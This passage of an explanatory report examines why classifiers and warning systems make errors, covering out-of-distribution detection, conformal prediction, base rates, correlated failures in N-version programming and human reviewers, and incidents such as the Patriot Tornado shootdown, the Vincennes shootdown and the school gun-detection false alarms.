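(If brighter spots usually moved farther, Σ would take that into account. With a correlation of 0.8, a spot two standard deviations too bright and two too slow would have a D² of 40 from the launch average instead of 8.)

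The detector flags the motionless glint because its measurements are unusual. It does not flag the row of sunlit clouds, whose cause is unusual but whose measurements are exactly as close to the average launch as the missile's. A different formula would not solve the problem in general, because if sunlight and a plume produce identical measurements, any score computed from those measurements will also be identical.

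A novelty check of this kind would not have stopped the Soviet alarm of 1983 if the sunlight matched a missile plume in everything Oko measured. If the reflection was much brighter than any plume, the check might have flagged it. The published accounts do not give the brightness, so we cannot say which is more likely.

A trained network can also cause this problem by discarding differences that are present in the image. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training examples. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily, and detection was barely better than chance (AUC 0.537).

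To find out how much information the features had lost, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar images to train on, but even this classifier could not separate the two groups completely. Larger networks trained on more data preserved more of the differences, but the largest one tested still had an error of over 5 percent by this measure on a difficult set.

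### How well do detectors work now?

Researchers usually test a detector by mixing familiar images with images from categories the classifier does not know. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of the familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This share is the *false positive rate at 95 percent*. (Some researchers reverse the roles. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of tests, treat the unfamiliar images as the ones to detect, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.)

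The results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images researchers choose. "Near" images show similar kinds of object to the familiar ones, while "far" images are very different, such as handwritten digits when the familiar images are photographs of animals.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built an especially difficult near set from mistakes in ImageNet. It started with 2,597 test photographs that an earlier relabelling project had not matched to any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Annotators examined each one using reverse image searches and descriptions from an AI model, and kept the 655 that clearly showed something outside those categories. One showed a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

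The table gives results for EVA-02, which correctly classified 91.5 percent of ordinary test photographs, more than any of the other classifiers they tested.

| Unfamiliar images | Number | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 17,632 | 5.8% |
| NINCO, checked by hand | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, checked by hand | 31,802 | 18.8% |
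| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

Chance alone cannot explain the last result, since its margin of error is under 4 percentage points. But these images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are probably harder than most unfamiliar images. On the other hand, each figure comes from the detector that did best of 21 on that set. An engineer who does not know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose a detector this way, and would probably get worse results.

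Even an error rate that looks good can leave most warnings false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar. At the 95 percent setting, the detector wrongly flags 495 familiar images. With its error rate on NINCO, it also flags 83 of the unfamiliar ones, so about one warning in seven is correct. With its error rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about one in fifteen is correct.

Other recent tests show a similar gap between near and far images. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an error rate of 60.9 percent on NINCO but 18.2 percent on pictures of textures. *RankOOD* (2025) reports results with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, as the familiar data. The simple confidence method had average error rates of 48 percent on near images and 32 percent on far ones. Mahalanobis distance did no better, at 50 and 32 percent.

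A detector that works well for one classifier may also fail for another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On the same unfamiliar images from NINCO, the error rate of one confidence-based method ranged from 8.9 to 99.8 percent, depending on which dataset counted as familiar.

### Does it help to describe the unknown?

Another option is to use models like CLIP, which engineers can give names for things outside the known categories. The detector then measures how much of an image's total similarity to all the names comes from the known ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this with eight such models on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The average error was 77.8 percent without extra names, 58.6 percent with about twenty lookalikes per category supplied by a language model, and 13.8 percent with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects.

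So these models had mostly preserved the differences that mattered, but the detector had to be designed to look for them. That is encouraging if engineers can list the likely confusions in advance, but it helps less with a condition nobody has thought of.

Training a classifier on examples of "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images. Detection improved on most tests, but accuracy on altered images of familiar objects fell by more than 10 percent, which is a drawback because a useful classifier should still recognise a dog in a blurred picture.

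### When detection cannot be learned

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. They call detection *learnable* for a set of situations if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable error. The same guarantee must hold for every situation in the set.

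If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, the total error of a rule h is:

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

R_in and R_out are the classifier's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and its total error is a weighted sum of the two, with weights set by α. Detection is learnable only if, for every α, the lowest achievable total error equals the same weighted sum of the lowest R_in and the lowest R_out. This means that doing well on familiar inputs must not require doing worse on unfamiliar ones.

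This condition can fail when the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose launches are familiar, reflections are unfamiliar, and both always produce the same reading. A rule that accepts the reading is wrong for every reflection, so its error is α, the share of inputs that are reflections. A rule that flags the reading is wrong for every launch, so its error is 1 − α. If α is one half, either rule is wrong half the time, while the condition requires an error of zero. The better rule depends on how common reflections are, which the training data cannot show, however many examples they include, because they contain only launches. Fang and colleagues proved that this overlap makes detection unlearnable if every possible situation is allowed, unless the available rules are trivial.

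Fang and colleagues also proved that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable if the rules have limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), can accept infinitely many inputs, and, for any given input, include at least one rule that would flag it. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that removing all limits on the rules does not help, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and unfamiliar inputs might lie in any of them.

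Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

- There are only finitely many possible inputs, familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and the available rules are flexible enough.
- There are only finitely many possible distributions of familiar inputs, all within a bounded range, and for each of them one rule does nearly as well as possible on both familiar inputs and every kind of unfamiliar input.
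- Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance apart.
- The two do not overlap, and the probability of either familiar or unfamiliar inputs changes smoothly from one input to the next.

Garov and Chaudhuri proved the results about distance and smoothness. The number of examples needed may have no fixed limit unless all the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.

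Digital images technically meet the assumption of finitely many inputs, but there are too many possible images for this to help much. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images.

These theorems concern a single algorithm that must work in all the situations allowed. A detector for a particular task may face much easier situations, so the theorems do not imply that every detector fails. The assumption about distance also fits the test results, where far images are much easier to detect. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different algorithms for different settings rather than expect a universal one. To do that, engineers need some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

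### A set of labels with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* takes a different approach. It returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the correct one will be in the set. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any classifier and needs some labelled examples that the classifier was not trained on. With 99 such examples and a target of 90 percent, it works as follows:

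1. For each example, subtract the classifier's confidence in the correct label from 1. A high result means that the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new input, return every label for which the same calculation gives 0.70 or less, which means every label with a confidence of at least 30 percent.

If a car's software gives 48 percent to "pedestrian", 35 to "bicycle" and 17 to "vehicle", the set is {pedestrian, bicycle}. A planner could then allow for how either would move.

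The guarantee requires the old examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's result is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ignoring ties, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will produce larger sets.

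*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) notes that exchangeability is hard to verify and often fails in practice. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls below its target if difficult kinds of input become more common.

Suppose 90 percent of the calibration examples show clear weather and 10 percent show fog, and the sets contain the right label 94 percent of the time in clear weather but only 54 percent of the time in fog. The average is the promised 90 percent, but the promise does not hold for fog on its own. If half of the car's trips are in fog, the average drops to 74 percent.

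The guarantee also fails for an object outside the list of labels, because the set can only contain labels from that list. Conformal prediction does not protect against a familiar-looking input with an unusual cause either. If sunlight produces the same measurements as a launch, it gets the same set of labels.

### Guarantees for changing data

Several variants of conformal prediction relax the exchangeability requirement. In weighted conformal prediction, a calibration example counts more if inputs like it are more common in use than in the calibration data. In the fog case, each foggy example would count five times as much and each clear one about 0.56 times as much. This can correct for a change in the mix of inputs if engineers know the weights and if the right label for a given input stays the same. But it can't correct for a condition absent from the calibration data, because there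 are no examples of that condition to give more weight.

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists other variants, including methods for label shift and for data that arrive over time. Some choose prediction sets that remain valid across a range of possible shifts. Online methods can adjust the threshold as correct labels arrive. They suit weather forecasts, which can soon be checked, better than missile warnings, because there may never be a real attack to provide a label.

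Correia and Louizos point out that methods for dealing with a shift usually require advance knowledge of its type. Their own method uses unlabelled data from the new setting to estimate how much coverage has been lost and to recover some of it. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) also use unlabelled data and derive a minimum coverage for shifts of limited size. In tests on small images, their method reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger sets of labels.

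### When there is no safe way to abstain

A system can *abstain* from choosing a single label when a detector flags the input or a conformal set contains several labels. If an error causes a loss E and abstaining causes a loss A, abstaining is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds A/E. For a chest X-ray, abstaining might mean a second reading by a doctor. The threshold is 1 percent if a mistake is 100 times as bad as the extra reading, and 50 percent if it is twice as bad. This rule requires an estimate of the probability of error, which is least reliable for unfamiliar inputs.

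Abstaining is much riskier when there is no time for a second opinion. A car that is unsure about an object must still brake, steer or continue, and stopping suddenly on a highway can cause a crash. At the 95 percent setting, a detector that checks 1,000 familiar objects an hour would wrongly flag about 50 as unfamiliar. Cutting this to one an hour would require a more tolerant threshold, which would also accept more unfamiliar objects.

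A default response can be dangerous too. In Tempe, Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg an unknown object but did not slow the car. The A320 kept its spoilers and thrust reversers locked by default, which was safe in the air but dangerous on the runway in Warsaw.

In missile warning, too, commanders have no neutral choice when a satellite system reports "unrecognised signal". They still have only the minutes before a possible impact to decide. They risk missing an attack if they treat the signal as harmless, or acting on a false alarm if they treat it as a launch.

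## Would a second sensor or a human check catch the error?

A detector that cannot detect its own errors needs an outside check by another sensor or a person. That check helps less if the same circumstance can cause both to be wrong, which engineers call a *common-cause error*. Their agreement is then much weaker evidence of a correct classification than it seems.

### What one alarm is worth

The *base rate* is how often an event occurs, before anyone takes an alarm into account. Suppose a warning sensor checks for an attack again and again, and there is a real one in 1 check out of 100,000. The sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of the other checks. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

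P(event | alarm) = b · d / [b · d + (1 − b) · f]

Here b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With these invented figures, the result is 0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.00099999), or about 1 percent. The sensor correctly classifies 99.9 percent of harmless checks, yet about 99 out of 100 of its alarms are false because harmless checks far outnumber attacks.

The table covers 100 million checks, including 1,000 real events. In the last row, a condition affecting both sensors makes the second one err in an extra 10 percent of the first one's false alarms.

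| What reports the event | Real events reported | False alarms | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 99,999 | 1% |
| Two independent sensors of the same quality | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| The same two, with a shared condition | 980 | 10,100 | 9% |

An independent second alarm multiplies the odds of a real event by d/f, which is 990. With the shared condition, it multiplies them by only about 10. A better second sensor would hardly help, because even if it never raised a false alarm for reasons of its own, the chance of a real event after both alarms would still be about 9 percent. To reach 50 percent, engineers would have to find the shared condition and reduce its effect until it triggered the second sensor in fewer than 1 percent of the first one's false alarms.

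Requiring two sensors to agree also increases the number of real events missed, from 10 of the 1,000 with one sensor to 20 with two.

Cazares applies the same reasoning to the imaginary cargo scanner described earlier. Of its 590 alarms, 90 are real, or 15 percent. If a slower and more expensive scanner examines only those 590 items, it flags 88 of the real threats and 20 harmless items, so 81 percent of the final alarms are real. The improvement comes partly from the first scanner, which raised the base rate from 1 percent to 15. But the calculation assumes that the second scanner rarely flags the harmless items that the first one flagged. If it flagged another 10 percent of them, only 56 percent of the final alarms would be real.

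People notice when most alarms are false. Cazares describes a 1987 attack on an American warship off Bahrain that killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the audible alarm because the beeping bothered him, and the radar operator was looking away when the visual warning appeared.

Nobody knows the base rate of a nuclear attack, and it presumably rises in a crisis. If it were 1 in 10,000, a single alarm from the sensor above would have a 9 percent chance of being real. It makes sense to take an alarm more seriously when war is more likely, but an exaggerated fear of war also makes a false alarm more convincing. Podvig argues in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that if planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption dominates both their checklists and the judgement of the officers who use them.

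### Two kinds of physical evidence

The United States tries to keep its sensors' errors independent by requiring evidence from two different physical effects, a rule called *dual phenomenology*. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, two different sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Infrared satellites detect the burning motor, and ground radars detect the missile itself minutes later (Hart and Goldwater, 1980, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*).

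A condition that triggers a false alarm in an infrared satellite should rarely trigger one in a radar, and vice versa. A cloud that reflects sunlight into a satellite's telescope does not produce the radar echo of a missile in flight, and the Moon can return a radar echo but has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. A second infrared satellite, such as the one the Soviet Union added in 1984, gives weaker protection because the same source of heat could trigger false alarms in both satellites.

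Confirmation takes time, and missiles launched from submarines can arrive much sooner than the roughly 30 minutes a land-based missile needs. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the radars and command posts early in an attack.

Readings from two sensors can also match without revealing a rocket's purpose, so a second sensor would not have settled the 1995 alarm in Russia. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The predicted area of threat from one of them looked unusual, and American officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of their three levels of alert.

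The rule for retaliation does not prevent a single sensor from starting an alert. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and reported a launch and an impact. This looks like another case of a working sensor mislabeling a real object. A spent rocket has no burning motor, so the satellites probably did not confirm the launch, but officers still held a Threat Assessment Conference. Four such conferences took place in the period that Hart and Goldwater examined. Real objects in flight caused two of them, including this one, and false data inside the computers caused the others.

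Independent sensors are of little use to an officer who sees only a combined result. The satellites and the main radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four command posts. Data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analysed them and passed on the results. After a failing chip corrupted those results in 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare them, under most conditions, with the data that came directly from the sensors.

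### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have tried to get independent checks from software too. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a vote among three should be far more reliable than any one of them.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to examine a set of radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, using the same specification, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared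 their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

If program i fails with probability p_i and the failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail on the same case is:

P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one)

P(none) is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). P(exactly one) is the sum, over all 27 programs, of the chance that the given program fails while the other 26 succeed.

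The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates from these rates that two or more should have failed together in about 127 cases, but they did so in 1,255. Eight programs failed at once in two of those cases.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer that rounds its numbers. Others had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, and forgot that the angle they form could be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults occurred in two or more programs, and the shared faults appeared in programs from both universities.

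Voting still helped, though much less than the theory predicted. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, about an 18-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold, by a rough calculation from their individual failure rates.

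These were ordinary programming errors, which this report counts as faults. A gap in the specification would be a worse problem for N-version programming, because every program that follows the specification has the same gap. If three teams had written Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software from the same incomplete document, all three programs could have stored the early signal, and a vote among them would then have missed the error.

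### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment measured the quality of a "casual programming process" in a classroom, that the programs were too small to differ much, and that a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own project at the University of California, Los Angeles, where six programs in six languages had contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one pair of identical faults.

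Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is a mistake, because a vote fails when programs give wrong answers to the same case, and different faults can cause that too. They found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had tested for independence. Later testing of that group's accepted programs revealed five more faults, including another identical pair. Identical faults made up a much higher share of these than of the faults found before acceptance, which suggests that ordinary testing removes shared mistakes less effectively than individual ones.

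They also pointed to a larger experiment led by NASA, which used 20 programs from four universities and a method close to the one used in Los Angeles. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reported that failures in this experiment were not independent either. The research group included both Knight and John Kelly, one of his critics, so it is hard to dismiss the finding as the result of one careless experiment.

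The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor model of the aircraft industry. Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not extend to other programs. They objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, but never claimed it was useless. US aviation rules were commonly taken to allow one failure of a critical system in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

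### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

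Using different suppliers did not prevent shared failures. In 158 pairs of programs, the two programs came from different coding tools and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same cases. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

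Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues present as a success. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, and almost any partners would outvote it. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. Voting only removed errors that most of the group did not share. The worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases because at least two members had the same misunderstanding.

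### A Tornado labelled as a missile

People seem to offer a more independent check than another program, since they can use knowledge the detector lacks. Petrov did this in 1983 when he considered how a real attack would begin. But a person can depend on the machine for all the relevant information.

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles found around the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base.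 A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen then showed a missile coming straight at them.

The crew could check whether an aircraft was friendly using *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a system in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without the cockpit showing a warning. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

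The missing reply was a common-cause error. The computer already used the lack of an IFF response as one reason to label a track hostile, so when the crew took the same silence as confirmation, they counted one piece of evidence twice. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF, which the inquiry listed as a contributing factor. But if the aircraft's equipment had no power, it probably would not have replied to that form either.

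Information from outside the battery might have helped more. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

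The American investigation placed less blame on the Patriot. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, it attributed the misclassification to failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules. The two accounts are compatible, but the British one explains more. Designers can expect some friendly aircraft to have broken transmitters in a war, and the Patriot's broad criteria made that fault a reason to fire.

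The base rate also mattered. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that US and allied forces quickly won control of the air. That left many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles in the sky, so even a low error rate per aircraft could make a large share of the alarms false. Automatic defence would have made more sense under heavy missile attack. Breaking Defense reports that of 11 Patriot launches in the war, two hit allied aircraft, one of them a US Navy F-18.

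Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience with Patriot, who wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", but their training had not prepared them to doubt the system's label, and a human check could have added only that doubt.

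### An airliner over the Gulf

People can also misread data that are largely correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation compared the crew's reports with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. Aegis had tracked the aircraft climbing steadily and had received a civilian IFF code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one associated it with a military code. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew interpreted the data.

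The design of the displays had made this easier. The system measured altitude accurately, but the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to work that out by comparing successive readings on a small display in the middle of a battle. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the Vincennes and Patriot incidents together, argues that decisions by procurement officials and contractors about the software were central to such accidents, though human error also contributed.

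Telling operators to trust their computers less would have addressed the Patriot accident but not the Vincennes one, where the crew needed to rely on their computer more.

### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who used it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although it contradicted gauges they knew were reliable.

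Expertise offers professionals only partial protection against wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice themselves and made it wrong for 12 of the images.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
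| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Training people about AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues described a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those whose advice had no added errors.

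Knowledge of AI also affects how people use its advice. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with help from a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more.

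These experiments measure how often people accept errors planted by researchers, who make errors far more common than they are in a good working system. Someone who gets advice from a system that is right 999 times out of 1,000 has reason to follow it. But the results matter for anyone who counts a human reviewer as an independent check. If the reviewer accepts 65 percent of the false alarms from the sensor in the first table and 99 percent of the real ones, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises only from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent.

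Interfaces can increase or reduce automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that they contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots. A reviewer who must record a judgement before seeing the machine's label at least cannot copy it, though this takes more time.

### A snack bag in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been holding an empty crisp bag. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which was connected to the school's cameras, labelled the bag as a gun.

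Omnilert said its reviewers examined the image and passed the alert to the school district's safety team within seconds. That team decided there was no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal did not realise this and contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with their guns drawn, made the student kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

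At the detection stage, the system appears to have misclassified the image without malfunctioning. The cameras supplied a real image, and nobody has reported an equipment failure. Omnilert said the process "functioned as intended" because it led to rapid human review.

Human reviewers at the company confirmed the software's error, and the district's safety team corrected it. The company's reviewers worked from the same ambiguous image as the software, so whatever made the bag look like a gun could mislead them too. The safety team's correction did not reach the person who was about to act. In warning systems, a cancellation needs to reach everyone the alarm reaches, at least as quickly. The police, who had less information than anyone before them, knew that a school had reported a gun but apparently not that the safety team had rejected the report.

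Because guns are rare in schools, even accurate detection software can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical school district, software checks a million images of objects on each of 180 school days and wrongly reports a gun in one image out of a million. If one real gun appears each year, about 180 of the 181 alarms will be false. Reviewers then have to reject nearly every alarm while staying alert for the real one.

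A similar error got past human reviewers in December 2025 at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. Software from another company, ZeroEyes, labelled a student's clarinet as a rifle. The student was wearing a military-style costume for a themed dress-up day. ZeroEyes employs people to examine every detection before it alerts a school, but they passed this one on, and the school went into lockdown until police found the clarinet. The company defended the decision, saying it was better to be safe. The reviewers were looking at a picture, and the costume probably made the clarinet look more like a rifle. They didn't know about the dress-up day, but someone at the school could have told them.

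Such software can also miss a real gun, and making it less sensitive would increase that risk. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria, and Omnilert's software did not detect the gun. Officials said the cameras did not have a good enough view of it.

### Machine learning in nuclear warning

Nuclear-armed states have to decide how far to use trained classifiers in systems where one mistake could be catastrophic. The debate in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about how AI might inform human decisions, since few people openly propose letting software decide whether to launch. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, argued that AI could sort warning data faster and give leaders more time, while people still made the decision. Late in 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for human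 control over nuclear weapons that use AI in their command systems.

The main arguments for machine learning are speed and *discrimination*, the ability to tell one kind of event from another. Satellites and radars produce far more data than officers can examine in a few minutes. Hart and Goldwater called it a continuing problem to make the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without flooding the system with irrelevant signals. A trained classifier could compare brightness, colour and movement together, and might separate reflections from rocket plumes better than a fixed threshold. It could be trained on many real launches and on decades of recorded clouds and sunlight.

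There are no recordings of a large nuclear attack. Developers can simulate one, but the classifier then learns the assumptions built into the simulation about how a war would begin. It could also learn a shortcut, such as relying on a pattern that appears in the simulated data but not in real sensor data. Testing it on more simulated attacks would not reveal this.

Testing for false alarms is possible but gives limited assurance. Suppose a classifier dismissed 3,703 harmless signals without a false alarm, the same number as the routine conferences Hart and Goldwater counted over 18 months. We could then be 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate was below about 0.08 percent. That is close to the rate in the first table, where only about 1 alarm in 100 was real. The test would not show how many real attacks the classifier would miss.

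Officers may also be unable to check the result. Podvig points out that in June 1980 satellites and radars showed them there was no attack, yet they still gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He asks readers to imagine an assessment from a sophisticated AI system in place of those numbers. Calling a higher command post would not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had produced the assessment. He considers having a human in the loop vital but concludes that it does not guarantee anything. He also thinks the type of technology matters less than the assumptions behind the whole network, which is a fair warning against blaming AI for much older problems.

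Whether a second sensor would catch the error therefore depends largely on where designers put the classifier. If a model reads only the satellite data, US officers can still check its output against the radar data. If a single model combines both sources into one threat score, an error in that model can affect everything the officers see, despite the two sensors. Showing them the raw reports as well would preserve some independence, if they have the time and training to use them.

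Officers may have less time to check a warning in the future. The Jamestown Foundation reports that China is developing the ability to launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first missiles explode, and warns that this creates more opportunities for escalation through false signals and misread data. Faster processing could give officers more time to question a warning, unless commanders use the time saved to launch sooner.

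## How do engineers look for conditions nobody has thought of?

Many of the repairs described so far came after the error. Engineers built a filter for the Moon's echoes only after the error at Thule, and Japan's agency replaced its earthquake system's grouping rule only after the system had issued dozens of false warnings. To find conditions that cause such errors before release, engineers can analyse a design for ways it could go wrong without a fault, test chosen combinations of conditions, and run simulations that search for failures. These methods find many problems, but they can't show that no others remain. Test driving can't easily show this either, because ruling out a rare failure can take hundreds of millions of miles.

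### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them.

| | The car copes | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the scenario | A dry road in daylight | Fog too thick for the camera |
| Engineers do not know the scenario | An odd vehicle that the car happens to handle well | Whatever causes the next surprise |

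They try to discover the unknown dangerous scenarios, then change the car until it copes with them. The process has seven main steps:

1. Specify what the function does and the conditions in which it may operate.
2. Identify the hazards, such as leaving the lane.
3. Look for functional insufficiencies, and for the triggering conditions that could activate them.
4. Improve the function or restrict its use.
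5. Test it in the known scenarios, then search for unknown ones.
6. Compare the remaining risk with a target and decide whether to release the function.
7. Monitor it in use.

ISO added a separate clause for the last step in 2022. A preliminary version of the standard, from 2019, had none.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the preliminary version to a generic car that drives itself on highways while a driver stays ready to take over. They worked for a research centre of the US Department of Transportation and also interviewed industry specialists. They identified four hazards, 59 triggering conditions related to the system's limits and 22 related to its users, and suggested 126 measures against them.

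The researchers identified some triggering conditions from the known limits of each sensor and program. To find others, they compiled 210 variables that describe roads, weather and traffic, partly from the US database of fatal crashes. That database has a code for trailers that sway or fishtail. Entries like this led them to notice that a car that follows the vehicle ahead when lane markings are missing might follow one that is swerving.

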